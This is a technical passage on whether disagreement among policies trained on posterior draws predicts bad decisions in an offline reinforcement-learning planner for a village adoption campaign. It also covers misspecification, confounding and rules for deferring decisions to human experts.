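One possible remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far a situation is from the training data. Vakalis tried an equal mix of the two, which slightly improved the ranking of errors in the original family of models but slightly worsened it in two others. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with prediction error in those two families.

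| Model family | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The gap between 0.78 and 0.42 also shows how much the result depends on the model. Lin and colleagues likewise say that, in offline reinforcement learning, the diagnostic accuracy of disagreement among sampled models depends on the ensemble. A planner therefore can't assume that votes in a village campaign would match the AUROC from one of these studies.

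Neither study tested whether disagreement predicts how much reward a policy loses, and prediction error is an imperfect substitute for that loss. Across five sizes of one published model, Vakalis found that total reward fell as errors in predicting the robot's movement grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The models' errors in predicting reward stayed small and nearly constant, so a warning that predicted those errors perfectly would have missed the fall in performance.

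Q-Ising's policies could encounter unfamiliar states late in a campaign. They were trained on a record of random treatment, which produced less adoption than the policies did, so states with high adoption may be rare in the record. If the policies' votes behave like the predictions in Vakalis's experiment, they would be least informative in those states.

### Time as an alternative explanation

Disagreement can seem to predict errors because both grow over time. When Khan and Šiljak pooled predictions from all steps, the step number alone ranked physical errors as well as disagreement did. Within a single step, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.19 to 0.28.

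Votes in Q-Ising follow a similar pattern, nearly unanimous early in the campaign and scattered later. In a test that pooled all periods, the effect of time could therefore look like the effect of disagreement. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 decisions from simulated campaigns.

| Stage | Decisions | Scattered votes | Bad decisions | Scattered and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 400 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
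| Late | 600 | 420 | 240 | 168 |
| All | 1,000 | 460 | 280 | 172 |

About 10% of early-stage decisions and 40% of late-stage decisions are bad, whether or not the votes scatter. Scattered votes therefore don't help predict whether a decision is bad once the planner knows the stage. In the pooled data, however, 37% of decisions with scattered votes are bad, compared with 20% of the others. Flagging every late decision still predicts bad decisions better than scattered votes do, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.61.

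The timing of decisions could also hide a real relation between disagreement and loss. Mistakes may cause smaller losses late in a campaign, when the best communities are full and the remaining options are similar. Scattered votes would then look harmless in the pooled data, even if they predicted larger losses among decisions made in the same period.

The simulations by Nar and colleagues, which include 50 test campaigns in each village, could separate the two effects. For each period, an analyst could calculate the rank correlation across the 50 campaigns between vote entropy and the value lost from following the majority, then average the correlations over periods. The analyst would have to leave out the first period, because every campaign starts in the same state, with no adopters, and so gets the same votes.

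With 50 runs, a single period's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14 if there were no true relation. Averaging over periods and the 42 villages would make the estimate much more precise. The analyst should also compare runs with similar levels of adoption, because adoption can affect both the votes and how much a mistake matters.

### Votes on questions with a right answer

The clearest evidence about votes comes from language models. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) gave 2,750 questions to five copies of Qwen3.5-27B with the same parameters but different instructions, such as to check each step or to argue against the obvious answer. Jiang measured how well the share of votes for the majority answer predicted whether that answer was correct.

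| Questions | AUROC of the vote share |
|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several steps of reasoning) | 0.65 |
| MMLU (philosophy, logical fallacies and medicine) | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.80 |

The average was 0.77. Adding the model's own analysis of the disagreement, such as the strength of the minority's arguments, raised it only to 0.80, so the vote share alone contained most of the information that Jiang's methods could extract. The vote share could not distinguish right from wrong unanimous answers, because they all get the same score.

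More disagreement is not necessarily a better warning. Jiang also tested a mixed group that included another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two of the question sets. This group disagreed on fewer questions, but its votes were more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.65 to 0.68 on StrategyQA and from 0.80 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA.

These results are encouraging for vote counting, but the task is easier to score than a campaign. Each question has one correct answer, and an answer doesn't affect which question comes next. A planner's mistakes vary in severity and change the states it faces next. Jiang's copies also differed in their instructions, while per-draw policies differ in their parameter values and random seeds.

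### Disagreement compared with average confidence

Even when disagreement predicts errors, a simpler score may predict them better. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) compares two ways to choose which of a classifier's decisions a person should check. It simulates ensembles that sort cases into two classes, and changes only the order of the review queue, not the ensemble's answers.

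Each member gives a probability p for one of the classes. With H for entropy, the uncertainty of the average prediction has two parts:

H(average p) = average H(p) + D

The first part is the average of the members' individual uncertainties, and D is the disagreement between members. Ranking cases by D alone ignores any uncertainty that the members share. Two cases with three members each illustrate this.

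| Members' probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

If the averages are accurate, the answer is wrong 45% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. A rule based on entropy would send the first case to the reviewer, while a rule based on disagreement would send the second.

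Bernardino and Aparicio simulated 40 combinations of ensemble size and scatter, with 3 to 50 members, and repeated each one 200 times. The reviewer could check 10% of the cases. In every combination, ranking cases by disagreement alone caught a smaller share of the errors than ranking by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. In one setting with three members, about 51 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, and ranking by entropy caught about 21 more of them than ranking by disagreement. A score that used both average confidence and scatter improved on entropy by at most 3.7 points.

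They also proved that scatter can add less and less information about errors as the ensemble grows. In their model, each member's output on a log-odds scale is the sum of three terms:

output = ±μ + u + ε

The sign of μ depends on the correct class. All members share the error u, which has variance s². Each member also has a separate random error ε, with variance τ₀² in ordinary cases and a larger τ₁² in high-scatter cases. The ensemble answers according to the sign of the average output. With M members, the variance of the average is s² + τ²/M, so adding members averages out their separate errors but leaves the shared one.

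If the average output has size r, the probability of a wrong answer is

q(r) = 1 / (1 + exp( 2μr / (s² + τ²/M) ))

With many members, τ²/M becomes negligible and this probability is almost the same in ordinary and high-scatter cases. Bernardino and Aparicio proved that the difference is at most

0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

The next table uses μ = 1, s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and an average output of 0.5.

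| Members | Error probability, ordinary case | Error probability, high-scatter case | Largest difference the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 22 points |
| 20 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.3 points |

With 50 members, the scatter shows very clearly which kind of case the ensemble faces, but the reviewer gains little from knowing it.

The bound applies to one average output at a time and doesn't directly limit the difference in error capture. It also covers only ensembles that average their log-odds, while the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities. The two rules can give different answers. For example, log-odds of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, which means a probability below 0.5, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.64.

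More fundamentally, the bound may not apply to policies trained on posterior draws because averaging them doesn't cancel out uncertainty about parameters. In Bernardino and Aparicio's model, the members make separate errors, which do cancel out when the ensemble averages them. If A is the best action under 60% of the posterior and B under 40%, an ideal ensemble will split about 60 to 40 whether it has 20 policies or 2,000. The majority still has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a larger ensemble only estimates that chance more precisely.

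The comparison with entropy doesn't carry over directly either. A vote doesn't include a confidence, so the average entropy within members is zero and vote entropy equals disagreement. For policies, the closest equivalent of average confidence is the gap between the averaged Q-values of the two leading actions. A test of vote dispersion should therefore check whether dispersion predicts losses better than this gap does.

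The bound is more relevant to the scatter that comes from seed noise. Suppose training error leads 34% of the policies trained on a single draw to vote for the slightly worse of two actions. The expected split is 66 to 34 for an ensemble of any size, but the worse action wins less often in a larger ensemble. With 20 policies, it wins outright about 4% of the time and ties about 6% of the time. With 100 policies, it wins less than 0.1% of the time.

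## When do all the policies agree and still choose badly?

Policies trained on posterior draws can all choose a bad action if they share an error. The draws differ only in the parameter values of a single model, so disagreement among the policies doesn't measure doubt about the model's formula, the recorded data or the reward. Collecting more data of the same kind often makes the shared error look more certain.

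### Unanimity from a wrong model

Suppose the planner knows that a visit to A succeeds half the time. A visit to B succeeds 60% of the time late in a campaign, when many neighbours have accounts, but only 30% of the time at the start. In the record, 80% of the visits to B came late. The planner's model gives B one success rate for all months. This is *misspecification*, which means that no parameter value makes the model match the real process.

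Overall, 54% of the recorded visits to B succeeded (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3), so the posterior settles around 0.54. A new campaign starts with no account holders, so the planner should visit A first. But the draws favour B more as the record grows.

| Recorded visits to B | Successes | Posterior probability that B is better | Chance that all 20 policies choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 71% | 0.1% |
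| 200 | 108 | 87% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 540 | 99.4% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 2,700 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The table assumes that each policy is optimal under its own draw. An early visit to B actually yields 0.2 fewer accounts on average than a visit to A. Expected regret doesn't reveal this loss either, because with 1,000 recorded visits it is about 0.00003 accounts when calculated from the draws.

The posterior settles on 0.54 because that rate has the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence measures how badly a model's probabilities q fit the true probabilities p:

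KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The divergence is summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over early and late visits in their recorded proportions. It is 0.0294 for a rate of 0.54 and 0.0326 for a rate of 0.50. If two rates were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior odds between them after n visits are roughly e raised to n times the difference in their divergences. The odds of 0.54 against 0.50 are therefore 1.4 after 100 visits, 25 after 1,000 and about 9 million after 5,000.

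Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior concentrates near the points with the lowest divergence among those the prior allows. The result needs further conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual condition on the prior is not enough.

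A 2012 theorem by the same pair shows that, under conditions that *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) summarises, the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows as the data grow. The width of that curve can be wrong as well as its centre. Suppose residents of B decide in pairs, so 1,000 visits contain only 500 independent decisions. A model that treats all 1,000 as independent gives the success rate a posterior standard deviation of 0.016, but the estimate would really vary from one record to another with a standard deviation of 0.022. The policies' votes would then be too lopsided even if the centre were right.

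None of these theorems fits Q-Ising exactly. Most concern independent observations, while the network record is one long sequence of dependent ones. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions but requires a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior. Logistic regression has a concave log-likelihood, but Q-Ising's spike-and-slab prior is not log-concave. The posterior will probably still concentrate in a similar way if the network keeps returning to the same kinds of state.

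### A logistic model of contagion

The network study's model is misspecified by design. In the simulations by Nar and colleagues, each adopted neighbour has a separate chance of passing the product on, whereas the fitted model adds up the neighbours' influence inside a logistic function. The difference is clearest when nobody has adopted and the planner does nothing. The true chance of adoption is then exactly zero, but the fitted model still predicts a positive chance because a logistic function never reaches zero.

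In one of the small blocks of the synthetic network, a neighbour who has adopted the product has an 80% chance of remaining an adopter and, if so, a 10% chance of passing the product on, or 8% in total. The table compares the true chance of adoption with a logistic curve that matches it exactly for households with three or six neighbours who have adopted.

| Adopted neighbours | True chance of adoption | Logistic curve |
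|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

At the start of a campaign, this curve predicts about 7 spontaneous adoptions among the block's roughly 63 nodes, but the true number is zero. If most of the record came from households with three to six adopted neighbours, a longer record would reduce the uncertainty about the curve, and the draws would agree on the wrong prediction.

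Every test starts from zero adoption, a state that is almost absent from the training record. The planner treats someone in every period and treatment always works, so each period ends with at least one adopter. In the synthetic network, a rough calculation from the rates of spread and dropout gives long-run adoption of about 70% in the small blocks, so most of the 100-period record probably shows adoption there that is already high.

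The gap is smaller in the villages. In the tests, random treatment led to average adoption of less than 4%. With almost 15 links per household, more than half of households would have no neighbours who had adopted if the adopters were evenly spread. A logistic curve fitted to such a record should be fairly accurate near zero, but errors are more likely at the higher levels of adoption that a good policy reaches.

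Nar and colleagues report the model's fit in the villages as an AUROC, pooled over households. A high AUROC shows that the model ranks adopters above non-adopters, but not that its probabilities are right. In the table above, both columns rise with the number of adopted neighbours, so the logistic curve would have the same AUROC as the true process. Pooling also makes a high AUROC easier to reach, because a model can score well just by recognising which communities adopt fastest.

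Wrong forecasts need not lead to wrong votes, because a policy that learns from recorded rewards can compensate for a forecast that is always too high. The near-unanimous early votes for fast-spreading communities, for example, were sensible. Nar and colleagues did not compare Q-Ising with a version that uses the true contagion formula, which they would need to do to measure how much the logistic formula reduces performance.

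The paper's regret theorem separates the effect of a wrong formula from parameter uncertainty. More data can shrink the parameter error ε_θ to zero even if the formula is wrong, because ε_θ measures the distance from the logistic model's own population parameters. The effect of the wrong formula would enter through Δ, which need not shrink with more data.

### Confounding in the record

The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the observed history influenced both the choice of whom to treat and the outcomes. The simulated records satisfy this assumption because a random rule chose the groups, but a real adviser's record might not.

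Suppose visits to B succeed 70% of the time in months when its residents have just sold their harvest and 40% of the time in other months. Visits to A always succeed 60% of the time. The adviser knew about the harvest and made 80% of the visits to B in good months, but the record doesn't mention the harvest. B's recorded success rate is 64%, which looks better than A's. If half of future months are good and the planner can't tell which, B's success rate will be 55%.

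Every posterior draw reflects the same 64%, so with enough data all the policies choose B. Bootstrap and random-seed ensembles would make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the analyst could discover the problem by comparing early visits with late ones, but here the analyst can't make such a comparison because nobody recorded the harvest.

Analysts can still estimate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain a result. The *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio that such a cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. A high E-value means that only a very strong unrecorded cause could do so.

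### A shared reward, state and penalty

A result can have a high E-value and still depend on a questionable reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose among six drug regimens, using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The main tests used conservative Q-learning. The reward depended on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with each point worth 0.167. One version also included a penalty for early deterioration.

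Rhee used a separate Q-function to estimate how much better the learned policy was than the doctors' decisions. Each estimate averaged 15 runs, from five splits of the data with three random seeds for each. With the deterioration penalty, the estimated gain was 0.0101, or about 6% of a point on the disability scale. The p-value was 0.0002, and the approximate E-value was 18.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were when they arrived. To test this, Rhee trained a program to predict each patient's outcome from information other than the treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the reward.

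| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome and deterioration, unadjusted | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Prediction subtracted from the outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Predictions subtracted from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One-year outcome, unadjusted | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| One-year outcome, prediction subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

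The repeated runs clearly indicated a gain with one reward and a loss with another. Their intervals reflect variation between data splits and seeds, but not uncertainty about the reward.

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". It differs from the harvest example because the record included each stroke's severity. In an exact evaluation, subtracting a prediction based only on pre-treatment information would not change the gap in value between any two policies. The large changes in the table therefore suggest that the learned policies or Q-functions had errors related to severity.

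The three-month rewards also differ in more than the prediction, because the adjusted reward leaves out a penalty for death and a bonus for little or no disability. The final one-year rewards differ only in whether Rhee subtracted the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome, and the gain disappeared in that comparison too. Rhee did not use posterior draws or test whether disagreement among policies would have given a warning.

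Q-Ising's 20 policies also share a reward, a discount factor, a pessimism penalty and a division of households into groups, and any of these can make them all choose the same action. Suppose visiting A is worth 30 now, while visiting B is worth 100 a year later. With a monthly discount factor of 0.8, the later gain is worth only 100 × 0.8¹² = 6.9 now, so every policy chooses A. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth 54, so every policy chooses B.

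The penalty can have a similar effect. If the record contains few visits to C, a strong penalty lowers C's value in every policy. The policies may then all reject C only because the data on C are thin. All the policies also receive the same group averages, so none of them can respond to differences between households in the same group.

### Effects the record cannot identify

A record fails to identify an effect if different sizes of the effect would give the same probabilities for all the recorded outcomes. Suppose groups A and B have never had account holders at the same time. Once both do, adoption might speed up or stall. A model can represent either possibility with the term λ · x_A · x_B, where x_A and x_B are the shares of each group with an account. The term is zero throughout the record, whatever the value of λ. If the shares later reach 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2, and values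 of λ from −1 to 1 give predictions as much as 0.4 apart.

Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, study this problem in materials science, where researchers may have tested two elements separately but never together. They prove that if fitted models all omit the same term in the same way, they can agree perfectly while a wide range of answers remains possible. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow that range.

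Posterior draws can reveal the gap if the model includes λ with a wide prior. The draws then scatter over the prior, and the votes may split. But Q-Ising's prior favours negligible effects. For a community of 50 households, it gives a 98% chance that the community's influence is close to zero. If the record contained no information about that influence, there would be a 67% chance that all 20 draws put it close to zero.

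In this case the ensemble would usually hide an effect that the data do not identify, although Nar and colleagues suggest that it helps to recognise such effects. Unidentified effects are probably rare in the village simulations, where a random rule treated every community many times, but they could be common in the records of an adviser who never visited some groups.

Sevi and Laulainen also tested whether disagreement shows which pairs of elements are hard to predict. They used measurements of about 2,200 catalysts in each of four systems. For each of 60 pairs, they trained models on catalysts that lacked at least one of the two elements, then tested them on catalysts that contained both. Their ensemble combined up to seven types of model, including Gaussian processes, random forests and neural networks, rather than posterior draws.

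Disagreement did not clearly predict difficulty when Sevi and Laulainen measured difficulty with three model types and disagreement with four others. The correlation was 0.043, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.49, which is too wide to rule out a useful relation. They had first measured disagreement with all seven types, including the three used to measure difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.62, with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 0.79. Even after the split, both sets of models included Gaussian processes.

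A stricter test fitted the relation between disagreement and difficulty in three systems, then used it to predict difficulty in the fourth. The median R² was −0.53, which is worse than guessing the fourth system's average for every pair. The fitted relation also changed direction from one system to another. The three model types ranked the pairs by difficulty in nearly the same order, but their disagreement did not reliably show which pairs were hard.

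A few measurements of the missing combinations were more informative than disagreement. With 20 measurements per pair, about 3% of those available, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty in an unseen system was 0.48 to 0.54, compared with −0.03 for disagreement. R² stayed between −0.11 and 0.08, so the measurements helped to rank the pairs but not to predict how large the errors would be.

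### Partial remedies

Training policies on several model families can split a vote that would otherwise be unanimous and wrong. In the example with early and late visits, the analyst could train ten policies on the single-rate model and ten on a model with separate rates for each stage. With 1,000 recorded visits, the first vote of a new campaign would usually split ten to ten.

That split depends on giving each family the same number of votes. If the analyst weighted the families by posterior probability, nearly all the votes would go to the two-rate model, because its best fit makes the data about e²⁹ times as likely. That weighting is ideal when one of the families is right, but if all of them are wrong, the weight tends to move to the family with the lowest divergence, and the vote can again become unanimous and wrong.

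Experiments have not consistently shown a benefit from mixing families. Mixing made votes more informative in Jiang's tests of language models, but it did not make disagreement a reliable warning in Sevi and Laulainen's tests.

Wider priors help with effects that the record does not identify. If Q-Ising used only the wide part of its prior, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, the draws for an unidentified influence would include strongly positive and strongly negative values. But widening the prior does not correct a wrong formula. In the single-rate model, any prior that allows every success rate leads to a posterior near 0.54 once the record is long. The choice of prior can also dominate the results, as it did in Valdettaro and Faisal's sepsis study.

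Checking a model's fit can expose a wrong formula if the check covers the situations in which the policy will act. The single-rate model exactly matches the total of 540 successes in 1,000 visits. But it predicts 108 successes in the 200 early visits, and there were only 60, a shortfall of almost seven standard errors.

For Q-Ising, an analyst could check untreated non-adopters with no adopted or treated neighbours. If their forecast adoption rate is 11%, about 22 of 200 should adopt, but none will under the contagion process. This kind of check can't rule out confounding, because a model can fit a confounded record perfectly.

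The analyst can test a shared reward by repeating the training with other reasonable rewards, as Rhee did. Rhee's six-step checklist for medical policies includes this test and a comparison against simpler causal methods. The checklist comes from experience with one registry, and nobody has validated it on others.

The analyst needs new data or an outside assumption for effects that the record does not identify. Sevi and Laulainen simulated choosing 15 new measurements for each pair of elements. Models built around the missing interaction had a median squared error 25% lower than models with the same number of generic features. Choosing the measurements to estimate that interaction, rather than at random, reduced the error by a median of 11%. The planner's equivalent would be a small trial that brings A and B into the campaign together.

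## When should scattered votes make a policy hand the decision to a person?

A policy should hand a decision to a person when acting alone is likely to lead to a larger loss than asking would, counting the person's own mistakes. Researchers call this handover *deferral*. Scattered votes can be a reason to ask, but the size of the loss from a wrong choice also matters. Several methods use posterior draws or ensemble disagreement to decide when to ask. They have done well in simulations and on past records, but most measure how much the draws or policies disagree, not how much a wrong choice would lose.

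### The cost of asking

A planner who acts alone should take the action a* with the lowest expected regret, and loses R(a*) on average over the posterior draws. A planner who asks pays the cost c and then loses R(h), the expected regret of the person's choice h. Asking is therefore better when

R(a*) > c + R(h)

Suppose that asking the expert carries a penalty of 1, that the expert makes no mistakes, so R(h) is zero, and that the votes split evenly between two actions. If each draw's preferred action is better by 0.01, either action has an expected regret of 0.005, so the planner should pick one without asking. If it is better by 10, the expected regret is 5 and the planner should ask.

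Asking an expert helps less when the expert can be wrong. If the expert finds the better action only 80% of the time when 10 is at stake, R(h) is 2 and the total expected loss from asking is 3, which is still less than the 5 from not asking. At 60%, the total is 5 and asking gains nothing.

The person also has to know something that isn't in the record. An adviser who judges from the same record would make the same choice whichever draw is true, so R(h) can't be lower than R(a*). But an adviser who knows when the harvest was sold may be worth asking even if all 20 policies agree. You can't tell this from the draws, because the expected regret computed from them is close to zero when they share an error.

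### Thresholds on votes

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the top action's lead falls below a threshold, such as 0.3. The table compares this rule with the regret rule, assuming a penalty of 1 for asking and an expert who makes no mistakes.

| What the draws favour | Votes for A and B | Lowest expected regret | Vote rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A by 0.01, half B by 0.01 | 10, 10 | 0.005 | ask | pick either |
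| Half A by 10, half B by 10 | 10, 10 | 5 | ask | ask |
| 90% A by 20, 10% B by 60 | 18, 2 | 6 | take A | ask |
| 95% A by 1, 5% B by 1,000 | 19, 1 | 0.95 | take A | take B |

The vote rule asks unnecessarily when the options are nearly equal, and fails to ask when a small minority of draws predicts a large loss. When the votes split 19 to 1, the planner doesn't need an expert, because B's expected regret is below the cost of asking. But the vote rule picks A, whose expected regret is 50.

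Votes are a fair substitute for regret when the stakes are similar in every state. If the difference in Q-value between two actions is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ everywhere, each penalty for asking corresponds to one vote share. With σ = 5 and a penalty of 1, the planner should ask whenever the top action has less than about 69% of the votes. With σ = 50, the threshold rises to about 95%. With σ = 2, the planner should never ask, because even an evenly split vote has an expected regret of only 0.8.

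A threshold set for one value of σ can fail badly at another. A planner who uses the 69% threshold in a state where σ is 50 would act on a vote of 80% to 20%, with an expected regret of 5.6. In the villages, σ probably changes during the campaign, so a single vote threshold would be hard to justify.

### Review budgets

An analyst often knows how many cases an expert can review but not what each review is worth. The analyst can then set the threshold using decisions held out of training, by estimating the policy's regret on each of, say, 1,000 of them and sorting the estimates. If the expert can review 5% of decisions, the threshold is the 50th highest estimate. If experts are better at some cases than others, the analyst should subtract their expected regret on each case from the policy's before sorting.

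The threshold also indicates whether the budget is the right size. If the 50th highest estimate is 0.8 and each review costs 1, the last few reviews cost more than they save. If each review costs 0.2, the planner should pay for more reviews.

Vote entropy ranks decisions coarsely. Twenty policies choosing among three actions can produce only 44 different splits, so many decisions will tie at the threshold, and the analyst needs a second score, such as estimated regret, to choose between them. The held-out decisions used to set the threshold should also come from campaigns that the policy ran, with the expert making the decisions it handed over. Records of randomly assigned treatments contain a different mix of states, so a threshold set on them could send far more or far fewer than 5% of decisions to the expert.

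Experts who fall behind make each further question more expensive. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a queue for experts, who are always right. The model's confidence can come from agreement among several of its own answers, which is a vote, though not one among posterior draws. They proved that the best policy sends a question to the queue exactly when

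(cost of an error) × (chance that the answer is wrong) > (cost of a review) + (expected cost of the extra delay)

Suppose an error adds a loss of 10, a review adds 1, each waiting question adds 0.5 per period, and the experts clear one question in half of the periods. In the last period, sending one more question to the experts adds an expected delay loss of 0.5 if the queue is empty and 5.5 if five questions are waiting. With the review included, the total is 1.5 for the empty queue and 6.5 for the queue of five. Accepting an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 4, so the system should send the question to an expert when the queue is empty and accept the answer when five are waiting.

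Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system learns whether an answer was right only when it asks the experts. If early reviews happen to make a confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system stops asking at that level and never finds the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, 9 correct answers in 10 reviews give a bound of 0.16, so the system usually keeps asking. With 900 correct in 1,000 reviews, the bound is 0.84.

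A planner who reviews only scattered votes has the same problem, because no one checks the unanimous decisions. It would help to use part of the review budget on a random sample of them. If an expert reviews 59 sampled decisions and finds no bad ones, the planner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of unanimous decisions are bad, provided the expert can recognise a bad decision.

### Decisions in sequence

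A planner that weighs a question against only the current decision can ask too rarely. In the earlier example, where the planner never learns which of two actions is better, each month's choice has an expected regret of 0.5, for a total of 2.5 over five months. If asking carries a penalty of 1, no single month justifies it, but one question in the first month could settle all five decisions. The planner should compare the penalty with the regret the question would prevent over the rest of the campaign.

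Early errors can also cause more errors, because they take the policy into states where it has had little training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If a program that copies an expert errs in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its total error over T steps can be as high as T²ε when it acts alone. For 25 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 6.25, compared with 0.25 if errors did not affect later states.

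Waiting to ask can remove the option or make the answer useless. If adoption dies out in a community because the planner left too early, an expert consulted the next month can't undo the loss. So the useful comparison is between asking now and acting now with the option to ask later.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, built a method on this comparison. It starts with a fixed treatment policy and a record of clinicians' decisions. The analyst samples several models of how patients respond from the posterior, then works backwards from the last period. Under each sampled model, the program computes two values for every state:

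- the value of following the policy now and deferring later where the rule requires it
- the value of following the clinician now and deferring later where the rule requires it, minus a cost c

The program defers to the clinician when more than a fraction τ of the draws give the clinician a higher value. Here the draws vote on whether to defer, not on which treatment to give.

The penalty c for asking keeps the program from asking about nearly equal options. If every draw puts the difference at 0.01 and c is 1, no draw votes to ask. But a loss above c counts as one vote, whatever its size. If τ, the fraction of votes needed to ask, is 0.5, the program would not ask about a treatment that loses 1,000 in only 5% of the draws.

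In one of the tests by Joshi and colleagues, a simulated patient moves through eight states, one of which has a reward of −5. The treatment policy makes that state more likely by choosing badly in three earlier states, where rewards still look good. The full method deferred in those earlier states, while a version that considered only the next reward deferred in the bad state, after the bad choices had been made.

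The other tests used a diabetes simulator and records of HIV treatment. The table gives the value of each approach before subtracting the penalty for deferral, with the share of decisions that went to the expert in brackets.

| Task | Policy alone | Expert alone | Deferral with several draws | Deferral with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state simulation | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 (51%) | 8.0 (51%) |
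| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 (40%) | 36.7 (30%) |
| HIV, change to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 (34%) | 9.3 (52%) |
| HIV, different virus subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 (46%) | 6.5 (37%) |

Using several draws made a large difference in both HIV tasks and almost none in the simulations, possibly because the simulated data left less uncertainty about the model. Deferral also beat the expert in most tasks, though the two margins of error overlapped in the first HIV task. Deferral can beat the expert when the policy is better than the expert in some states. No patient received treatment under the method, so the HIV values are estimates from past records. Joshi and colleagues report each method at its best settings.

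### Clinicians' decisions as the default

In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe a program that follows the clinicians' usual action unless the posterior strongly supports another one. The program identifies the usual action as the one recorded most often in that state, and it doesn't consult a clinician when the decision is due.

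The method splits the posterior draws into two halves and uses the first half to vote on the best action. It then computes the fraction of draws in the second half for which the winning action is no better than the clinicians' action, and takes the winning action only if that fraction is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05. Testing on separate draws keeps chance features of the first half from making the winning action look better than it is.

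An ensemble of 20 would leave ten draws for the test. The fraction could then change only in steps of 0.1, so with α = 0.05 all ten draws would have to favour the new action. If the true share in its favour were 80%, the action would still pass about 11% of the time. Sonabend-W and colleagues used 250 to 500 draws for the posterior distributions they plot.

The test counts draws and ignores the size of the gain or loss, so it can err in both directions. Suppose a new treatment is better by 4 under 90% of the draws and worse by 4 under the rest. Its average advantage is 3.2, but it fails the test at α = 0.05. Another treatment is better by 1 under 96% of the draws and worse by 1,000 under the other 4%. It passes, although it loses about 39 on average.

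Claxton's objection to significance tests in health economics applies to the first treatment, since keeping the old one means choosing what is probably worse. But clinicians may have had reasons for their choice that the record omits, which would justify some preference for it. A planner could express that preference in units of value, for example by requiring an average advantage of at least 2, instead of requiring a minimum share of draws.

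Sonabend-W and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated task in which a swimmer must swim upstream to earn a large reward. With 200 recorded episodes, the method did well whether the recorded behaviour was nearly expert or noisy. Copying the recorded behaviour also worked well there.

They also used records of almost 13,000 patients with sepsis. With 1,000 states and 25 treatments, the training data contained only about four decisions per combination of state and treatment. The program hardly ever departed from the clinicians' decisions, and Sonabend-W and colleagues concluded that these data could not support a better policy. Some methods that did depart from those decisions had much lower estimated values. This is evidence that the test prevents harmful changes when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that the test finds useful ones.

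### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have more experience with systems that request a person's help during a task. In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert's actions, and many versions let it request more demonstrations. These requests are meant to avoid a mistake now and to improve the program's later decisions, but a planner with a fixed policy gets only the first benefit.

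In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) let a learner act only if ten networks gave similar actions and their average was close to the expert's action. They noted that the tolerance for error should be smaller near dangerous states, and used disagreement among the networks as a proxy for closeness to danger. They argued that experts avoid danger, so dangerous states are rare in the training data and the networks disagree there. That argument doesn't apply to the village record, because its communities were chosen by a random rule rather than by an expert.

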